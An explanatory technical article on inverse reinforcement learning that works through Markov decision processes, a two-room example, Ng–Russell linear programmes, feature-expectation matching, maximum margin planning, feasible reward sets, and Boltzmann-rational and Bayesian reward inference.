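# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Recovering Rewards from Demonstrations, State Sequences and Single States

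## The inverse problem and the terms needed to state it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a driver, a shopper, an animal or a robot. The observer has a record of the agent's behaviour and a model of its surroundings, and looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. A reward function assigns a number to each situation according to how much the agent values it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which IRL takes its name, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. IRL is called inverse because it starts with the behaviour and infers the rewards.

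People usually want to solve the inverse problem because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for actions that bring the car's speed closer to that of neighbouring traffic and −1 for actions that do the opposite. That rule doesn't stop the car from merging right in front of another, so the designer adds a term for distance, then has to weigh distance against speed, and so on. Human drivers already balance these when they merge, and recordings of them exist. The method also works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes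 by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ (together, the *dynamics*);
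- a reward function $R$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. A reward that depends on the state alone, $R(s)$, is a *state-only reward*. This is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it can be made whether or not the observer saw the agent's actions.

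A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a higher value from any state. Write $V(s)$ for the value under an optimal policy, and $Q(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ first, whether or not it is a good idea, and acting optimally afterwards. With a state-only reward,

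$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Substituting the left-hand formula into the right-hand one gives the *Bellman equation*, in which $V$ appears on both sides. Under this equation, a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess at $V$, using the right-hand side to compute a new $V$, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge on the one solution.

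### A world with two rooms

Suppose a house has two rooms, A and B, and each room has the same two buttons, "go to A" and "go to B". Pressing a button always puts the person in the room it names for the next step, so pressing "go to A" in A means staying there. The person receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in B and 0 for each step in A. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward one step away counts for half and one two steps away for a quarter.

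The best plan is to get to B and stay there. Someone already in B collects 1 now, a discounted half at the next step, a quarter at the one after, and so on, so $V(B) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$. Someone in A collects nothing now and is in B one step later, so $V(A) = 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Repeated substitution converges to the same values more slowly. Starting from a guess of zero for both rooms, it gives (0, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (0.75, 1.75) for (A, B), and the distance to (1, 2) halves each time.

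The four $Q$ values follow:

| Present room | Press "go to A" | Press "go to B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| B | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

Pressing "go to B" is better by 0.5 in either room. Being in B is worth more than being in A whichever button is pressed, so even the worse button in B (1.5) has a higher value than the better button in A (1). The choice of button depends only on comparisons within a row.

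### Forward and inverse

The calculation above solves the *forward problem*, which is to find the behaviour given the dynamics, the discount factor and the reward. Rawat and Rust write it as a function from those three inputs to a policy. The *inverse problem* is to recover the reward from the policy. An observer of the two rooms would know how the buttons work, see somebody press "go to B" every time, and try to recover the rewards of 0 and 1. Usually, more than one reward function fits the policy.

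In practice the observer has to estimate the policy from the agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate this statistical problem from the inverse problem of recovering the reward. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the observer can estimate $\pi(a \mid s)$ by counting how often the agent chose $a$ in $s$, and the estimate converges on the true probability as visits accumulate. Counting which state came next gives the dynamics in the same way. More data of the same kind does not make recovering the reward from the policy and dynamics any easier.

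If the agent never errs, counting may not reveal what every action does. A person who always presses "go to B" gives the observer no evidence about the other button. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by studying agents that try every action with positive probability. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of IRL instead assumes that everything in the MDP except the reward is known, which is the more common approach. Either way, the observer also needs a model of how the agent uses the reward to choose actions. The agent might optimise perfectly or only tend to pick the better button.

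### What the answer is for

How much an observer needs to recover depends on their aim, and three aims recur in this literature.

Someone who only wants to copy the behaviour may not need a reward. *Behavioural cloning* uses ordinary supervised learning on the recorded state-action pairs to train a program to predict the action from the state. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator was pursuing anything. In the two-room example, a clone copies the behaviour perfectly by learning to press "go to B".

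Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that each button leads to the other room. The clone keeps pressing "go to B", so it stays in A and earns no reward. An observer who had inferred that the person likes B can solve the forward problem again with the new wiring and correctly predict that a person who knows about the swap will press "go to A". Predicting behaviour in a changed environment is the second aim, and the standard argument for IRL over cloning. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, hold that a reward function transfers better than a policy, since even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless. Economists call this point the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when the rules around them change, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy.

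In the wire-swapping case, it was enough to know that the person prefers B, but prediction can require knowing more about the reward. Suppose leaving A carries a one-off penalty. A person who gets a reward of 1 per step in B will move if the penalty is below 1, while a person who gets 10 per step will accept a penalty of up to 10. Yet both press exactly the same buttons in the original house, where moving carries no penalty. Rawat and Rust give the practical example of a driving system whose designers infer its reward from city traffic. If they fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves, the system may do well in the city and badly on country roads. A reward inferred this way has the same weakness as a clone. However, a clone or other purely descriptive model can predict the effect of a change if past data already cover enough variation in the thing that is about to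 change.

Past data often can't show what a policy change would do. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past data could not show the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust recount how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought, kept and sold cars under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would increase tax revenue, reduce carbon emissions and leave most citizens better off.

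"Better off" belongs to the third aim, learning what the person wants, which requires more than good prediction. Suppose the person keeps pressing "go to B" because they wrongly believe the heater is in B. A reward for being in B will predict their behaviour for as long as they believe this, but a helper who relied on that reward and carried them to B would not make them better off. To help, one has to separate the person's mistakes from their wishes, which is unnecessary for forecasting as long as the mixture is stable.

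### Three kinds of record

Most of the theory assumes that the observer sees everything the agent did, but often the observer sees less. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* features Alice and an unbroken vase, and a similar scene can show the difference this makes. Suppose the vase stands on the floor of Alice's living room, directly between the door and the kitchen, and Alice walks around it.

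A *demonstration* records where Alice was at each moment and what she did there. For example, she stepped left at the door, then forward beside the wall, and so on until she reached the kitchen. Demonstrations are the classic input to IRL, and Arora and Doshi define the problem in terms of them.

A *state sequence* is the same list without the actions. A ceiling camera that takes a picture every second would produce one. The pictures show the order of events, but the observer has to infer what Alice did between pictures or do without those actions.

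A single state is the least informative record. For example, a household robot is switched on after Alice has left and finds an intact vase between the kitchen and the door. *Single-state inference* means treating this state as the result of a person's earlier, unseen actions and working out what they must have cared about for the room to look like this. An unbroken vase in a busy passage suggests that someone took care not to break it.

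In the two-room world, a person who starts in A and acts optimally might produce the demonstration (A, "go to B"), (B, "go to B"), (B, "go to B"). The matching state sequence is A, B, B. The single state at the end is B, and an observer who sees only that state cannot tell whether the person chose to go there or started there.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. In 1963, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba asked which criterion functions would make a given policy optimal under a system's constraints, and solved some simple cases. The best-known early treatment came a year later from Rudolf Kalman, who considered only systems governed by linear equations with constant coefficients, a single control variable, and criteria built from squared quantities. He showed that, under some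 technical conditions, a control law for such a system is optimal for some criterion of this kind exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

Others soon applied the idea to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, assumed that a human operator optimises some criterion and tried to compute it. They objected that engineers kept trying different criteria until the resulting behaviour looked good, as people often do when tuning reward functions, so the real criterion was the engineer's judgement. They also recognised that the inverse problem is trivial without restrictions, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some criterion. Their results, based on published mathematical models of human operators, were inconclusive.

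Economists came to the problem through the study of choice over time. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In Iskhakov's teaching notebook on the model, a bus comes into the shop every month and Zurcher chooses between routine maintenance and a new engine. Replacement is expensive now but saves trouble later, so his choices are evidence of how he weighed the two. Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's recorded decisions as probable as possible. Zurcher did not always make the same decision at the same mileage, so Rust assumed that he also saw things about each bus that the economist could not.

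Rust also had to decide how far ahead Zurcher looked. He concluded that the data clearly favoured a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 over one of 0, at which Zurcher would ignore the future altogether. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, points out that the test behind this conclusion had a p-value of 0.053, just above the customary 0.05 threshold. Ferrall also reprocessed the raw data and found errors in the original analysis. Most treatments of IRL take the discount factor as known, but Zurcher's case shows that this is a substantive claim about the agent.

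In 1998, Russell posed a machine learning version of the problem and called it inverse reinforcement learning. One motivation was to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, for which nobody can write down the reward in advance. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them.

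## Rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the simplest case, in which the demonstrator never makes a mistake. The observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state, and looks for rewards that depend only on the state and make those actions optimal.

### The Ng–Russell condition

Put the unknown rewards in a column $r$, with one entry per state. Let $P^*$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probability of each next state when the demonstrator acts as usual in $s$, and let $P_a$ be the corresponding matrix for some other action $a$. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition in two steps. The first finds the value $v$ of following the demonstrator's policy from each state:

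$$v = r + \gamma P^* v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = (I - \gamma P^*)^{-1} r$$

The second step compares actions. A state's own reward arrives whatever the demonstrator does there, so actions differ only in where they lead. The policy is optimal exactly when $P^* v \ge P_a v$ in every state and for every alternative $a$. Substituting for $v$ gives

$$(P^* - P_a)(I - \gamma P^*)^{-1} r \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

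The condition is easiest to read from right to left. The inverse matrix turns rewards into long-run values under the demonstrator's policy. Multiplying those values by $P^* - P_a$ gives the expected value of the next state under the demonstrator's action minus its expected value under another action $a$. This difference must be at least zero in every state.

In the two-room world, the demonstrator always presses "go to B" and the alternative is always "go to A". With a discount factor of 0.5,

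$$P^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.5P^*)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

So $V(A) = R(A) + R(B)$ and $V(B) = 2R(B)$. Both rows of the condition reduce to $R(B) - R(A) \ge 0$. The discount factor doesn't affect this result, because someone who starts in either A or B is in B from the next step on, so the two totals differ only in the first reward.

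The true rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B satisfy this condition, but so do 0 and 1,000, −5 and −4, and 3 and 3. Constant rewards satisfy it in every MDP, because all policies then earn the same. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help much. Vaidyanath, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, notes that this excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, such as 0 in A and a millionth in B.

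### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

Ng and Russell chose among the surviving rewards by solving a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software handles quickly. In Zhu and colleagues' version, it maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a \neq a^*} \big[(P^* v)(s) - (P_a v)(s)\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$$

subject to the condition above and to $|r(s)| \le r_{\max}$ in every state, where $a^*$ is the demonstrator's action. The first sum is the margin, which measures how far the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one in each state. The second sum penalises large rewards and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. The bound $r_{\max}$ is there because multiplying all the rewards by ten would otherwise multiply the margin by ten, without end.

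Only the optimality condition comes from watching the demonstrator. The analyst adds the margin, the penalty and the bound to express preferences about what a reward should look like. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains them as heuristics, on the grounds that a useful reward should clearly separate good policies from bad ones and that small rewards are roughly simpler.

The two rooms show how much the preferences decide. The margin is $R(B) - R(A)$ in each room, so with a bound of 1 the programme maximises

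$$2\,[R(B) - R(A)] - \lambda\,[\,|R(A)| + |R(B)|\,].$$

The answer is −1 for A and 1 for B if $\lambda$ is below 2, and 0 for both if $\lambda$ is above 2. No value of $\lambda$ singles out the true rewards, which are 0 for A and 1 for B. The person never showed a dislike of A, and the −1 appears only because it widens the margin. Zhu and colleagues allow the analyst to restrict the rewards to non-negative numbers when there is prior reason to. The programme then returns the true rewards for any $\lambda$ below 2, but only because of the restriction.

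In general, as with the 2 in this example, there is a threshold value of $\lambda$ at and above which the zero reward is optimal. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this threshold and recommend searching for a value of $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward. They treat $r_{\max}$ as a matter of taste, since it changes only the scale of the answer.

### How well the programme recovers known rewards

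Ng and Russell first tried the method on a 5 by 5 grid. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation by Shaz-5, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one. It chooses among four compass directions, with a 30 per cent chance of moving in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. The Gradient reproduces the original plots, in which the recovered reward becomes simpler as the penalty grows. Shaz-5's run gave a reward close to the true one. This is an easy test because the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares, and the penalty favours rewards of that kind.

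Zhu and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 would mean the two were proportional. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the same action as the demonstrator in 94 per cent of states. The constraints force the demonstrator's policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so in the other 6 per cent the two actions must be equally good, apart from rounding. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

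When there are infinitely many states, a table cannot list a reward for each one. Ng and Russell instead wrote the reward as a weighted sum of chosen *features*, numbers that describe a state, and looked for the weights. They checked the condition only in a sample of states because they could not check it everywhere. They also relaxed it, because the chosen features might not be able to express any reward that satisfies it exactly. The programme's objective adds the margin where the condition holds and subtracts twice the size of the violation where it fails.

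Ng and Russell tested this version on the mountain-car problem, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The true reward is −1 per step until the car gets there. The state consists of position and velocity, but the features described only position, using 26 bell-shaped curves spaced along the track. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, Ng and Russell divided the state space into 120 by 120 cells to compute a policy and imposed the condition at 5,000 states. Shaz-5 reports that the method produces a reward with the structure of the true one. The choice of features built in the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on velocity, which was correct here because the true reward changes only at the goal position.

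The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories and a way to simulate policies. It starts with a random policy and finds reward weights under which the demonstrator does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies to compare with the demonstrator, and repeats. Ng and Russell applied it to a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each move covers a distance of 0.2 plus some noise.

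All three algorithms can fail badly if the demonstrator isn't optimal. Suppose someone paces between the two rooms, pressing "go to B" in A and "go to A" in B. The first choice requires $V(B) \ge V(A)$ and the second requires $V(A) \ge V(B)$, so the values, and therefore the rewards, must be equal. The linear programme with a positive penalty returns zero for both rooms. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem with demonstrators who switch between goals, such as a snake in a video game that chases one piece of food after another. They cut the recording at each switch and fit a separate reward to each stretch. This requires knowing the switching times, which they took as given in the snake example.

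### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves a different goal. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, whether or not anyone learns the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The value of a policy is then

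$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. In the two-room example, the features could be "is in A" and "is in B". Someone who starts in A and always presses "go to B" then has feature expectations (1, 1), while someone who stays in A has (2, 0). The observer estimates the demonstrator's vector $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories. If the features describe only states, this estimate doesn't use the actions.

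The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to $\mu_E$:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find weights $w$, of length at most 1, that make the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the best of the policies found so far. Call the demonstrator's lead $t$.
3. If $t$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ to get a new policy.
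5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, a person can inspect the list and choose an acceptable policy, or the learner can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. This averages the policies' feature expectations, and some mixture always comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng also give a *projection* version, which replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a simple geometric formula.

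Suppose the demonstrator goes to B and the learner's first policy is to stay in A. The demonstrator's feature expectations minus the learner's are (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), so step 2 gives A a weight of about −0.71 and B a weight of about 0.71. The best policy for those weights is to go to B, as the demonstrator does, so the next lead is zero and the algorithm stops.

The proof that matching is enough takes one line. If the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then for any weights the assumption allows,

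$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \epsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 here. The true weights are among those allowed, so the learner does almost as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, even if no one knows what that reward is.

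The same line explains why the method doesn't recover the reward. It holds for every allowed $w$, so a successful match gives no reason to prefer one $w$ to another. In the example, once the learner goes to B, zero weights solve step 2 as well as any others. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantees depend on matching the feature expectations, not on finding the true reward.

Matching also works when no reward explains the behaviour well. The person who paces between the rooms, starting in A, has feature expectations of (4/3, 2/3). A learner can match them by always staying in A with probability one third and otherwise going to B and staying there. The learner never paces, yet earns the same expected total as the demonstrator under every reward that depends only on the room. If the person was pacing for exercise, the learner fails to achieve that goal, because no feature measures exercise.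 Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest difference, so the guarantee is weak when an important feature is missing.

### Grids and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About one region in ten carried a reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The learner approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories. One competing method copied the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, so it needed far more trajectories to cover a large part of the grid. Two others learned one rule per region and never reached the demonstrator's level, however much data they had, because good behaviour varies within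 a region.

For this grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. In theory, about 100,000 trajectories are enough to come within 10 of the demonstrator's total reward with 95 per cent probability. That number is sufficient for any problem of this size, and the experiment suggests that it is usually far more than necessary.

The second test was a highway simulator in which the learner's car goes faster than all the others. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each recording. The researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives some of the results, with the demonstrator's feature expectation first and the learner's second. The lane figures can be read as shares of time.

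| Style | Collisions | Middle lane | Right lane | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.60 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.74 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, return to the right lane to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.108 |
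| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.009 |

The learner copied each style recognisably. The match was loosest for the driver who tried to hit cars, whose imitator spent much less time in the middle lane than the driver did. Nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the learner's performance could not be scored against one.

The weights mostly make sense. The careful drivers have negative weights on collisions, the aggressive ones have positive weights, and the driver who ignores other cars has a weight near zero. But for that last driver, the algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane a weight of −0.51. The driver was never in either lane, and nothing in the description of the style favours one over the other. Someone who used these weights to predict what the driver would do if the middle lane were closed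 would confidently predict a move to the left lane without any evidence for it.

### Margins over whole paths

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns a single cost function that an ordinary route planner can use, which is less awkward for a robot than a mixture of policies. Each training example pairs a map, whose cells are described by features, with the path a demonstrator took across it. The cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, and the planner finds the path with the lowest total cost.

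Training looks for small weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than every other path on the same map. The required margin grows with the difference between the paths, so a path that strays by one cell needs only a slightly higher cost than the demonstrated one, while a path through different terrain needs a much higher cost. Zero weights fail because they give all paths the same cost. The method penalises violations of the margin but allows some, so it still works if the demonstrator occasionally takes a poor turn. *Inverse Optimal Control* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the result with two kinds of training path, which lead to different cost maps and different learned behaviours.

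When several cost functions fit the demonstrated paths, the preference for small weights and wide margins again determines which one is learned. The learned costs are useful for planning, but they aren't necessarily the demonstrator's own.

### Keeping the whole set

Every method so far chooses a reward partly on subjective grounds, so some researchers prefer to work with the *feasible reward set*, meaning all the rewards consistent with the behaviour. The Ng–Russell condition describes this set for an optimal demonstrator. The set is convex, so the average of any two rewards in it is also in it.

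Anyone who needs a single reward can then take a point in the middle of the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lazzati and Metelli (2025) that does this with reward *centroids*, which have a closed formula. A centroid is the average of all the points in a set. If both rewards in the two-room world lie between −1 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle, and its ordinary centroid gives −1/3 to A and 1/3 to B. The linear programme returned the corner at −1 and 1, the most extreme reward available. The centroid is a fairer summary of what remains possible, but it still depends on the bounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, it would be 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

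Kim and colleagues themselves ask what an observer can learn if none of the demonstrators is optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared number $\epsilon_k$, an upper limit on how far their performance falls short of the best possible. A reward stays in the set if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward. To test this, let $d_k(s,a)$ be the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time they spend in state $s$ taking action $a$. A reward $r$ passes if there are numbers $v(s)$ such that

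$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - \sum_{s,a} d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for all } k.$$

The first line makes $v$ at least the value of the best policy. The second limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of $v$. Both are linear in $r$ and $v$, so the set is as easy to compute with as Ng and Russell's. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Otherwise, dividing all the rewards by a large number would make every shortfall small.

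Suppose the rewards depend only on the room and add up to 1, and let $x$ be the reward in B, whose true value is 1. If an optimal demonstrator starts in A and goes to B, $x$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The pacing demonstrator earns a discounted average of 1/3 per step under the true reward, which is 1/6 less than the best policy's 1/2. If their declared limit is also 1/6, the feasible set runs from 0.25 to 1, so even this poor demonstration rules out a strong preference for A. Treating the same demonstrator as optimal left only equal rewards.

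Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if they spend enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has tried and their declared limit is small enough. For example, if the earlier demonstrators cover 100 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of their time on other pairs, a limit below 0.002 is enough. Kim and colleagues also prove that, under any reward in the set, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy for that reward by at most $\|d - d^*\|_1 + \epsilon$, where $d^*$ is the truly optimal policy's occupancy measure, $d$ is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and $\epsilon$ is the same average of their limits. Several people who are each good at a different part of a task can therefore be almost as informative together as one expert. Another theorem gives conditions under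 which a varied enough group suffices even though none of its members is close to optimal.

None of this rules out constant rewards, so Kim and colleagues still need extra criteria to choose a reward for practical use. In experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning large language models, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested.

The guarantees depend on the declared limits being true. If the pacing person's limit were set at 0.05 instead of 1/6, the feasible set would run from 0.425 to 0.65 and exclude the true reward. A limit that is far too high rules out no rewards. Setting it well requires knowing roughly how much reward the person is missing, which is hard to judge without already knowing what they want.

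## Rewards that make noisy behaviour probable

Suppose the person in the two-room house presses "go to B" nine times out of ten and "go to A" the other time, whichever room they are in. An observer who assumes flawless choices must conclude that the two rewards are equal, as with the person who paced between the rooms, because the occasional "go to A" must also be optimal. Limits on the demonstrator's shortfall, as in Kim and colleagues' method, keep unequal rewards in the feasible set but don't rank them. A probabilistic model of the demonstrator ranks them by assigning each button a probability under each reward, so the observer can work out which rewards make the whole record likely, including the slips.

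In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) compared the two approaches on a simulated helicopter. They made five recordings of imperfect hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's choices, then used each method to learn a cost function from the recordings. The controller from maximum margin planning did poorly under the true cost, because no cost function has an optimal flight whose features match those of the recordings. The controller from their own probabilistic method did at least as well as the recordings.

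### Boltzmann-rational agents

A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*. When it is near zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and when it is very high, the agent picks almost at random. The worse an action is, the less often the agent picks it.

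An agent who slips now will probably slip again, so the ordinary $Q$, which assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, is not quite the right measure of an action's value. The *soft Bellman equation* builds the noise into the values:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\tau).$$

The only change from the ordinary equation is that a smooth function replaces the maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that at temperature 1 this function is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Repeated substitution still converges on a single solution.

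In the two rooms at temperature 1, the true rewards are 0 and 1. Both rooms lead to the same two destinations, so their values differ only by the immediate reward, and $V(B) - V(A) = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.5, "go to B" is worth 0.5 more than "go to A" in either room. The probability of pressing "go to B" is therefore $e^{0.5}/(1 + e^{0.5})$, or about 62 per cent.

The calculation runs backwards just as easily. An observer who knows the temperature and the discount factor can take the frequencies of the two buttons and compute

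$$R(B) - R(A) = \frac{\tau}{\gamma} \log \frac{\pi(\text{go to B})}{\pi(\text{go to A})}.$$

A frequency of 62.2 per cent gives a difference of 1, as it should. A person who presses "go to B" nine times out of ten gets a difference of about 4.4. The frequency of slips measures how strongly the person prefers B, whereas a flawless demonstrator reveals only the direction of the preference. This measurement requires a new assumption about the temperature. If the temperature were 2 instead of 1, the same presses would imply a difference twice as large.

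### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a model of this kind to compute a probability for every reward function. The observer starts with a *prior*, which expresses how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions under a given reward. Bayes' theorem combines them into a *posterior*:

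$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a} \exp(\alpha\, Q^*(s_i,a))}.$$

Here $\alpha$, the inverse temperature, represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator, and $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal $Q$-function for the reward in question.

Suppose the observer in the two-room world starts with three equally likely possibilities: the person prefers A by 1, is indifferent, or prefers B by 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a run of "go to B" presses changes the probabilities as follows.

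| $R(B) - R(A)$ | Chance of one "go to B" | Prior | After 3 presses | After 10 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 62% | 33% | 57% | 89% |

After three presses, an observer who reported only the most probable reward would hide a 43 per cent chance of being wrong. The observer's confidence in the demonstrator matters as much as the number of presses. With $\alpha = 5$, three presses raise the figure in the last row to 86 per cent.

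Posteriors can also have several separate peaks. Ramachandran and Amir describe a four-state world in which the agent keeps returning to one state and from there sometimes stays and sometimes moves to two others. The agent might value the state it returns to or either of the two it moves to. The most probable reward would reflect only one of these explanations, so Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean as more representative.

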